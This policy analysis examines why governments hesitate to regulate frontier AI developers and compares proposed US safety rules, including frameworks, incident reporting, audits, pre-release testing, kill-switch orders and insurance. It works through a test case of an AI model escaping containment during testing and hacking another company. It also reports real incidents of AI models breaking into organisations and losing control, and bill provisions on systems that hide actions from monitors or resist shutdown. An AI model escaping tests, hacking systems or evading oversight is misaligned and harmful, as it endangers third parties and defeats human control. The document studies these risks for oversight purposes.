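Anthropic's timing is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear when the company learned of its models' break-ins. They went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), but Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic's staff knew in April and carried on, publicity probably prompted the disclosure. If they found the break-ins only when they reviewed old tests in July, the company acted fairly quickly.

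Dated internal test results, messages and minutes could settle that question by showing when staff learned of a problem, whether they proposed a pause before a journalist or regulator asked about it, and what reasons they gave. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's records public.

Comparing companies would also help. If fear of regulation was the main cause, developers that answer to the same authorities should have become more cautious together, including any whose agents never escaped. If the incidents were the main cause, the companies that had them should have changed most. This comparison is difficult because so many of the leading developers had incidents in the same few months.

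The most useful test may be how a company behaves after attention has faded. A two-week pause does a company relatively little harm when a rival is also holding back work. If OpenAI kept an unsafe model off the market for a year without pressure from a regulator, while competitors took its customers, self-restraint would be by far the best explanation.

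## Why do governments hold back from constraining companies they host?

Frontier developers bring their home governments tax revenue, military software and campaign donations, and officials fear that strict rules would drive those benefits to another state or to China. There is little evidence that developers would leave, since no frontier developer is publicly known to have moved because of a safety law. Some officials also doubt that anyone knows which rules would work.

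### Tax revenue and investment

California has the most investment to lose. Investors had put $366 billion of venture capital into its companies by August 2026, about half of it into Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026). The article gives this as 90 per cent of the US total, but also as three times what all the other states raised together, which would be 75 per cent. The governor's office puts the share at 75 per cent in a release relayed by Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts $7.7 Billion Revenue Surplus and Zero Projected Deficit* (2026).

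California gains from AI mainly when shares rise and it taxes the people who own them, because venture capital isn't tax revenue and developers can spend it on data centres in other states. The Los Angeles Times' *California's growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026) reports an official estimate that stock pay at large technology companies provided about 10 per cent of the state's income tax withholding in 2025, up from about 6 per cent three years earlier. The estimate covers listed companies such as Nvidia and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Forecasters had expected a deficit of $12.6 billion for the fiscal year, but by August they expected a surplus of $4.5 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *AI boom helps erase California's multibillion-dollar budget deficit* reports that state analysts warn the gains could quickly disappear in a downturn. A governor who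 has to balance that budget has a reason to avoid alarming investors, even without lobbying.

California sued OpenAI despite the state's dependence on the AI industry. The Attorney General is elected separately from the governor and doesn't have to balance the budget, so this dependence may do more to weaken new laws than to stop officials from enforcing existing ones.

### Rivalry with China

AP reports that President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and to the American stock market. The industry also makes the argument about competition. One of its first campaign advertisements praised a Texas candidate for supporting technology investment "so we can defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

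The worry is reasonable, because a rule that slows only American developers shrinks their lead over China, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average, and China's own rules barely address catastrophic misuse. But how much of the lead is lost depends on the kind of rule. If a review delayed every American release by a month, the public lead would shrink by a month and no further, provided developers kept training the next model during the review. If a rule slowed American progress by 10 per cent and Chinese progress not at all, the lead would keep shrinking and disappear in about six years, whereas a complete halt would eliminate it in seven months.

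The US government hasn't always put preserving the lead over China first either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. Officials may have hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Still, it is hard to justify approving these sales while arguing that American developers can't spare a month for testing.

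### The government as customer

A government that relies on a company's product may protect the company from complaints from others. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act for running dozens of gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre for xAI's Grok models. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. The department relied on a Pentagon declaration that the availability of xAI's model was "a matter of paramount national security", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

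In *Trump's Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit*, Paddison reports that the Justice Department told the court Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war against Iran. She cites a Harvard lawyer who says the government had never before intervened in such a suit to have the case against a private defendant thrown out.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused the Trump administration's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the act, according to an order quoted in Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's request for dismissal too, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.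 She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The case is about air pollution, so it is only indirect evidence on AI safety. But the government failed because the Clean Air Act lets residents sue. Residents can't sue under the state AI laws, so if an attorney general declined to sue a developer because the state needed its models, no resident could bring the case instead.

Being a customer also gives a government leverage, because it can refuse to buy from a developer that fails its tests. The administration that defended xAI in June also restricted Anthropic's models that week, so it doesn't protect every American developer.

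### Campaign money

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light federal rules, has raised $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its first major target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements claimed his approach would "crush innovation" and lead to job losses in New York.

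Bores lost his primary in June. The network spent about $8 million against him, while Public First, a rival group that favours stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic, which may also hope for rules that suit it better than they suit its competitors.

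In the November elections, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are a poor measure of influence, because many of the 41 were in safe seats. Some winners also take positions their donors oppose. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

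Political spending probably does more to stop laws than to decide who gets elected. A federal bill has to pass both chambers and escape a veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of those steps. The Bores race may also have frightened other candidates, but it hurt the industry too, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation.

### The objections to binding rules

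Legislators may also hold back because they don't know what would help. The bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) range from voluntary reporting of flaws to a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists. Laufer and colleagues showed that a badly chosen standard can make products less safe. This uncertainty is a good reason to be wary of detailed technical standards, but not to reject incident reports, which would reduce the uncertainty.

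Opponents of binding rules also argue that such rules protect large companies, because a company like Google can afford a compliance department more easily than a start-up can. There is some evidence for this from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that just after it took effect, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated. But the GDPR covers small firms as well as large ones, whereas SB 53 largely answers the objection by sparing smaller developers most of its duties.

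Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a month. A three-month review would then result in 3,000 deaths, and nobody would know who the victims were. To offset those deaths, the review would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by at least 0.3 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a chance reliably, so the argument doesn't settle whether a review is justified. It applies to licences and compulsory reviews, but hardly at all to the American state laws, which don't make developers wait for approval.

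Rules can go out of date before they take effect. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations has also become outdated. Legislatures can reduce the problem by letting a regulator update the details, as the EU and New York have done but California has not.

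In the United States, developers can also invoke the constitutional right to free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against part of a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and other disputed content. A developer could argue that a compulsory safety framework likewise forces it to state opinions on a contested subject. Courts more readily accept duties to disclose plain facts about a product, so requirements to report incidents and test results should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish judgments about future risk. A ban on publishing model weights might face a stronger challenge because courts have treated source code as protected expression, but weights differ enough from source code that the outcome is hard to predict.

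### Two predictions about regulatory competition

*Regulatory competition* occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep companies. It can lead to a *race to the bottom*, in which each government loosens its rules for fear of losing companies to a laxer one. It can also lead to a *race to the top*, in which governments tighten their rules because strict rules bring benefits such as access to a large market or customers' trust.

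A simple calculation shows when the first is likely. Let B be the yearly harm that a strict rule would spare the state's residents, T the yearly tax a developer pays, and m the chance that the rule makes the developer leave. If it leaves, the state loses both the tax and the protection. The rule is worth adopting when

(1 − m)B > mT, or m < B / (B + T).

Suppose the developer pays $1 billion in tax, and the rule would prevent $2 billion of expected harm worldwide. If a tenth of that harm would fall within the state, B is $200 million, and the state should adopt the rule only if the chance of the developer leaving is below 17 per cent. If the state counted the harm to everyone, it could accept a chance of up to 67 per cent. Home governments are therefore most tempted to under-regulate when companies can move easily and most of the victims live elsewhere. Harm from frontier AI can cross borders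 immediately, so most of the victims often do live elsewhere.

### Ireland and the technology companies

Under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, the national authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland. The Irish state also depends heavily on a few large taxpayers. Three corporate groups paid about a third of its corporation tax between 2017 and 2021, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council.

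Race-to-the-bottom theory predicts leniency in this position, and several early cases fit that prediction. Other countries' authorities objected to Ireland's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, overruled Ireland.

| Case | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
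| Facebook, data transfers to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

Ireland later became stricter without being overruled. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, and the other authorities raised no objection. By then its GDPR fines totalled more than €3.5 billion, the most in the EU, although companies were appealing against most of them and had paid very little. Pressure from the other authorities, larger budgets and growing experience probably all contributed to the change.

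Most of the companies in Ireland came for the low taxes, before it had a record on privacy enforcement, so that record doesn't show that lax enforcement attracts companies. The most important difference from AI is that other European authorities could outvote Ireland, while no board can outvote California or the US government. For frontier models, the EU has avoided leaving enforcement to the host country by giving the Commission that job.

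### Ships and their flags

Every merchant ship has a *flag state*, the country that registers it and is responsible for its safety. Owners can choose almost any flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept foreign owners for a fee. Together they register about 45 per cent of the world's tonnage. Shipping is much closer to a race to the bottom, because changing flags takes little more than paperwork and an oil spill usually reaches another country's coast. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil off France.

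European countries responded by inspecting the ships themselves. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, in force since 1982, port officials board foreign ships and can hold a dangerous one until the owner repairs it. The share of inspections that led to detention fell from about 9.5 per cent in 2000 to less than 4 per cent in 2012. Newer ships and stricter international rules also contributed to this decline.

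The system also gave registries a reason to improve. Ships from flags with good records face fewer inspections, which saves their owners time, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long been on the list of best performers. Even in an industry known for competing on lax rules, registries can therefore start to compete on safety if ports reward it. However, since 2022 many tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have moved to weaker registries, such as Gabon's.

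A ship has to enter port to do business, so inspectors can board and detain it. A frontier model can serve European customers from a computer in Texas, and a model that its developer uses only internally never reaches a foreign market. Port officials also check ships against detailed international conventions, and frontier AI has nothing comparable. On the other hand, a shipowner can change flags in days, while a developer would have to move thousands of employees to change countries.

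### Has any developer left?

Developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The state then passed SB 53, a weaker law. OpenAI stayed and later asked for a stricter version. When Attorney General Rob Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025, he announced that it had also committed to stay in California.

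Investors haven't left either. Texas raised about a fortieth as much venture capital as California in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire exodus?* (2026), which cites the "inability" of the top AI companies and investors to set up elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 requires little of companies and a boom this large could hide much discontent. A law that could stop a training run would be a much harder test of whether companies and investors would stay.

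Large companies can move their headquarters, as Tesla did in 2021, when Elon Musk moved it to Texas after a dispute over pandemic rules. But a frontier developer would gain little by moving within the United States, because New York's and Illinois's laws cover companies from other states. If it moved abroad, it would escape more of the rules that apply to development, but it would risk losing staff, government contracts and perhaps access to American chips. It would still have to meet the conditions of any state or country where it sold its models.

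A threat to move only the training is more credible, since xAI already has its largest data centre in Tennessee. This is a reason for a law to cover the company and its sales, as well as the place where it trains.

### Pressure for stricter rules

In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They add that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limit data centres or related construction, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

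People who vote against a data centre don't necessarily support AI safety laws. In a survey that The Conversation's contributors ran in August, 28 per cent of respondents raised environmental worries when asked about data centres, and only 13 per cent voiced distrust of AI or its makers. Gallup asked about regulation more directly and found in September 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The question mentioned only that one drawback of regulation, so support might fall if people also had to accept lost jobs or a smaller lead over China.

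The new Democratic majorities can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

Some Republicans are worried too. The 15 signatories of the August letter to OpenAI, all Republicans, told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). On 23 September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and public investigations of incidents. They argued that the laboratories' incentives "make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed or effectiveness" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge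 Congress to Regulate AI*). Many reports call their letter bipartisan, but it is weaker evidence of Republican concern because only one signatory, Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond, is a Republican.

The companies have asked for national rules as well. Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026) reports that the September letter cites OpenAI's head of global affairs, who called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. Such calls make it harder for a politician to claim that any binding rule would ruin the industry, but they may also be self-serving. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta had earlier asked for national standards in place of differing state laws. A weak federal law that displaced the state ones would leave them with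 fewer duties than they have now. A company's support for a particular bill that would burden it would be a better sign of sincerity.

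## Which rules could form a common safety floor?

A *safety floor* is a set of safety duties that every frontier developer must meet and that a jurisdiction may exceed. The best candidates are requirements that developers follow a safety framework with minimum contents, report incidents and near misses quickly, and pay for an independent audit. These duties cost little compared with holding back a model, and they can cover models that a developer uses only internally. Someone must also have the power to stop a dangerous system. Government approval and compulsory insurance are harder to include because they require testers and insurers that may not exist yet.

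Bills in Congress contain concrete versions of most of these rules. None had passed by early December 2026, and sponsors must reintroduce any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

- The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers frameworks, incident reports, audits and emergency orders. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.
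- The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. It is in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
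- The American AI Security Act would require the NSA to review models before release. Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, MeriTalk reports.
- Anthropic has shared a private draft with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It resembles the FRONTIER Act but would leave the decision to stop a model to a judge.

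The July 2026 break-in suggests a test case for all of these rules. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased frontier model internally, and the model gets onto the internet, breaks into another company's servers and copies confidential files. Nobody is hurt, and the victim spends a few million dollars on repairs.

### A safety framework with minimum contents

California already makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides how much to promise. The FRONTIER Act would have a regulator set minimum contents:

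1. Within 180 days of the act becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary reviews them at least once a year.
2. Large developers publish a framework within a year of the act becoming law. It must cover, among other things, risk thresholds, the security of model weights, and decisions about internal use.
3. The company follows its framework. If it makes a material change, it publishes its reasons within 30 days.
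4. If the company breaks the rules, the US Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each day of the violation, and a court order to comply.

This closes the gap that vague promises leave in California's law if the Under Secretary writes demanding requirements, such as a ban on hacking tests on any computer with a route to the internet. A lenient Under Secretary could instead approve wording much like what companies use today.

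Most leading American developers already have frameworks, so the main cost is the safeguards themselves. The penalties may be too low. In the earlier example of a developer that gains $150 million by skipping safety tests, the daily fine would take 150 days to cancel the gain. The court order would matter more, because a company can't pay to ignore it.

The act will also become weaker as training becomes more efficient, because developers could build dangerous models below its compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could bring models below the compute threshold within the law.

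The framework duty would apply in the test case because the act covers a developer's frontier models both before and after release. But the duty would help only if the framework covered how to contain a model during tests. The act's list of topics doesn't expressly include that, so the Under Secretary would have to add it.

### Incident reports that include near misses

Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator that hears only about them learns slowly. Aviation authorities therefore also collect reports of near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

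California's SB 53 doesn't cover most AI incidents in which nobody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act uses similar categories but drops the death-or-injury requirement for two of them: unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law-enforcement agency within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the victim of a break-in can alert the regulator.

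The act doesn't define "loss of control". A model's escape from a test onto the internet should count, but a failed attempt probably wouldn't, even if it exposed a flaw that the next model could exploit. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework that, according to Crowell & Moring, would also cover failures of critical safeguards. It would therefore catch more near misses.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report when a system hides its actions from a monitor or interferes with an order to shut down, even if this causes no harm. But it would give them 15 days to report. Moran has also written the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that would send reports to the Commerce Department. If Congress passed both bills, a developer could have to report one incident to two departments on different deadlines.

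Each report takes a developer little work, but a broad definition could require a great many. Under such a definition, OpenAI would have had to file more than 80 reports of lost control, by its own count. A regulator could reserve the 72-hour deadline for real escapes and accept a monthly list of failed attempts.

The main danger is that companies will stay silent. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of discovery, $500 million of contracts at stake and a single $1 million fine, silence cost about $100 million on average. If the fine grew by $1 million a day for a year, that average would rise to as much as $173 million (0.2 × ($500 million + $365 million)). Reporting would cost much less, as long as the report stayed confidential.

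Under the FRONTIER Act, however, state attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports and can sue developers. The act has no equivalent of the pilots' waiver, so a company that reports a near miss could be giving evidence to an official who can sue it. A waiver limited to harmless, promptly reported incidents would make companies less afraid to report, without excusing those that hide incidents.

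### Independent audit

The FRONTIER Act requires every large developer to pay for a yearly outside *compliance audit*, which checks whether the company followed its own framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also hire a *verification organisation* licensed by the Under Secretary to assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

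1. The verifier gets access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records.
2. At least every six months, it sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for changes before the government sees it.
3. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
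4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

An audit gives the regulator the information it lacks. A small agency can't read every company's internal records, but it can read a verifier's report and ask follow-up questions. The verification duties explicitly cover internal use, which outsiders would otherwise see least.

Besides paying the fees, developers would have to give more people access to valuable secrets. Finding enough qualified people would also take time. The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on the work. If the rules took their full 180 days and licensing followed immediately, the first companies would have to comply about 18 months after the act became law.

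The verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree, because nobody knows how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths. The act itself doesn't require companies to make the fixes a verifier recommends, although the Under Secretary can write rules on when fixes become compulsory. It also shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to deter careless work instead.

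In the test case, a verifier might have noticed that the testing environment was insecure, but it might also have missed the problem because of when it visited. Afterwards, the Under Secretary could order an immediate assessment without waiting for the next scheduled report.

### Government testing before release

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would give the NSA access to a new model before release, along with details of its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend the review once, by 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.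 A substantial modification would trigger a new review.

This would make the voluntary scheme in President Trump's June order mandatory. Gottheimer says that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. That is a good argument for having the government run weapons-related tests, since the people who know what a dangerous answer looks like may be unable to share that knowledge with a private firm.

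NSA reviews would delay releases. If five developers each released or substantially changed a model six times a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews to do annually. It would have about two and a half under way at any time if each took 30 days, or five if each took 60. As a rough guide to the budget, a June draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

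Any such scheme has to specify what happens if the agency falls behind. Gottheimer's bill lets the company release the model if the government misses its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let untested models through. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley, would instead bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it had gone through an Energy Department evaluation, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. An understaffed agency would then hold up the whole industry. Gottheimer's default suits ordinary upgrades, but it would make more sense to wait for the government's evaluation when earlier tests had shown a model to be dangerous.

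Government testing before release would not have helped in the test case, because the model escaped earlier, while the company was still testing it. Reviews could also add to the danger if the testers' environment were insecure, since checking whether a model can hack means letting it try.

### Orders to slow or stop a system

The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to have the technical means to stop its system from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the whole system down. If the Homeland Security Secretary determines that a covered incident has happened, the Secretary can order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed the order. Officials then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

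The act applies to a system only if the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new system for many months, because a system released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026. The Secretary must update the definitions every year and could correct this.

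The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set a much higher threshold for intervention:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, according to Baker Botts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trigger | An incident that has happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | A near-term risk on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
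| Review | The company can petition within 48 hours; the Secretary has five days to decide; a court can review the order | A first order lasts up to 45 days; a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable; courts can review the final order | The judge decides before the order takes effect |
| Internal testing | Exempt | Covered | Covers a model's "release or use", which may not include tests |

A company that defied an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could owe $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. Defying a FRONTIER Act order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

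These powers close a gap in California's law, under which a regulator who knows a model is dangerous can only fine its developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act before a disaster happens. The AI Kill Switch Act covers smaller incidents, but only after they occur.

A mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on a model. The AI Kill Switch Act limits this harm by directing the Secretary to consider slowing the service or switching to an earlier version before a complete shutdown. An official might also use the power to punish a company the government dislikes. Anthropic's proposal to involve a judge guards against this, and its draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The company has reason to worry, since it switched off two models in June after a letter from the Commerce Department. Courts usually take longer than officials,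 although judges can issue temporary orders within a day if necessary.

No order can recall weights that users have already downloaded. A shutdown may also fail if a company has never practised one, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require drills.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply in the test case. It applies only if the company already offers the system to others, and its definition of an incident covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The posted draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the Hugging Face attack and three days before the victim disclosed it, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The sponsors cited the attack when they announced the bill ten days later but kept the exemption for testing.

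The act could arguably still apply, because it defines red-teaming (testing in which people try to make a system misbehave) as happening "in a controlled environment", and a model that has broken into another company has left that environment. But the act doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could rely on that phrase instead. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* also concludes that the July attack would probably not have triggered the act. Congress could fix this by exempting a system's conduct only while the system stays inside the test environment, and by covering unreleased models.

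The FRONTIER Act covers internal testing, but a few million dollars of damage is far below its threshold. The Secretary would have to show that the model posed a risk of much greater harm.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets people harmed by a developer sue it for damages without a regulator's permission, which helps when the regulator doesn't act. Two bills would create new rights to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

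The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent for a company that could not pay for the damage it caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when compulsory insurance would correct this. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from such a rule, though the company did not fund the research.

Insurance can make a company more careful or less careful. When an insurer pays for accidents, the company has less reason to prevent them, which economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, charging more for risky conduct, making the company bear part of each loss, or refusing to cover it. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

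Take the earlier developer, worth $100 billion, that can save $150 million by skipping a safeguard, but suppose the 0.1 per cent risk is of a $200 billion accident instead of a $1 trillion one. The expected damage is then $200 million, so skipping the safeguard is still bad for society. What the developer does depends on its insurance:

- Without insurance, it skips the safeguard, because its own expected loss is still only $100 million.
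- With full insurance at a price that reflects the risk, its premium rises by $200 million if it skips the safeguard. It keeps the safeguard.
- With full insurance at a fixed price, it loses nothing by skipping the safeguard and keeps the whole $150 million. Its incentive is worse than with no insurance.

The insurer must therefore be able to see what the developer does. If the insurer noticed a missing safeguard less than 75% of the time, the expected rise in the premium would be below $150 million, so the developer would still skip the safeguard.

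Trout finds other reasons why AI developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, rivals benefit from their safety research without paying for it, and founders tend to be overconfident. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, including that of careful companies. An insurer can counteract all of these because its own money is at stake. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the developer's customers, since those people can't protect themselves by buying from someone else.

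Insurers don't always demand more care. Trout cites critics, including the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. A law that required cheap, general policies from any insurer could lead to the same failures.

Trout proposes a narrower rule that would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, through a single specialised insurer. Without rivals, the insurer would not need to cut prices to win business. Ideally it would be a *mutual*, an insurer that its policyholders own. OpenAI and Anthropic would then help pay for each other's accidents, so each would want the insurer to inspect the other closely. The rule would also ban *pure captives*, insurers that a company owns and uses only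 for itself, because such a company would be judging its own safety. Trout thinks the system would work best if developers had to pay for accidents whether or not they had been careless, or if the law directed all claims to one party.

The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Reactor operators must buy insurance, and they all contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident at any plant. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion, and federal law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. A similar limit for AI would make the risk easier to insure, but victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for further compensation.

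The premiums would be hard to set, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. If they were too low, developers would pay too little for risky conduct, and if they were too high, they could drive out safe companies. A mutual with a handful of members might also be unable to pay after one very large accident, and no payment could make up for a disaster that killed a large part of humanity.

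In the test case, the hacked company could probably sue under either of the new bills. Damages of a few million dollars would compensate the company but barely affect a large developer's finances. Trout's insurance wouldn't pay, because the loss is too small to count as a catastrophe.

### How the rules apply to an escape during testing

| Instrument | Version | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | FRONTIER Act | Yes, but it helps only if the framework sets rules for secure testing |
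| Incident report | FRONTIER Act | Yes, within 72 hours, if the escape counts as loss of control |
| Incident report | AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because it exempts structured testing |
| Independent audit | FRONTIER Act | Yes, for large developers; the auditor may or may not find the flaw in time |
| Government testing | American AI Security Act | No, because the company is not yet releasing the model |
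| Emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, for the same reason as its incident reports |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act | Only if the model threatens catastrophic harm |
| Emergency order | Anthropic's draft | Only if the model threatens catastrophic harm, a judge agrees and the draft covers tests |
| Liability | AI Agent Accountability Act, CLAIM Act | Probably; the victim could sue |
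| Compulsory insurance | Trout's proposal | No, because the loss is too small |

### Rules that support each other

A framework needs both minimum contents and an audit, because a vague framework would pass any audit and a good one is of little use if nobody checks it.

Emergency powers depend on fast reports. The July attack lasted about two and a half days, so a report filed at a 15-day deadline would have reached officials long after the attack ended. Even a report at 72 hours would have been slightly too late to stop it. The company must therefore be able to shut down its agents at once, with a government order as a backup if it refuses. This makes the AI Kill Switch Act's technical requirement more useful than its reporting rule, provided the requirement also covers models being tested.

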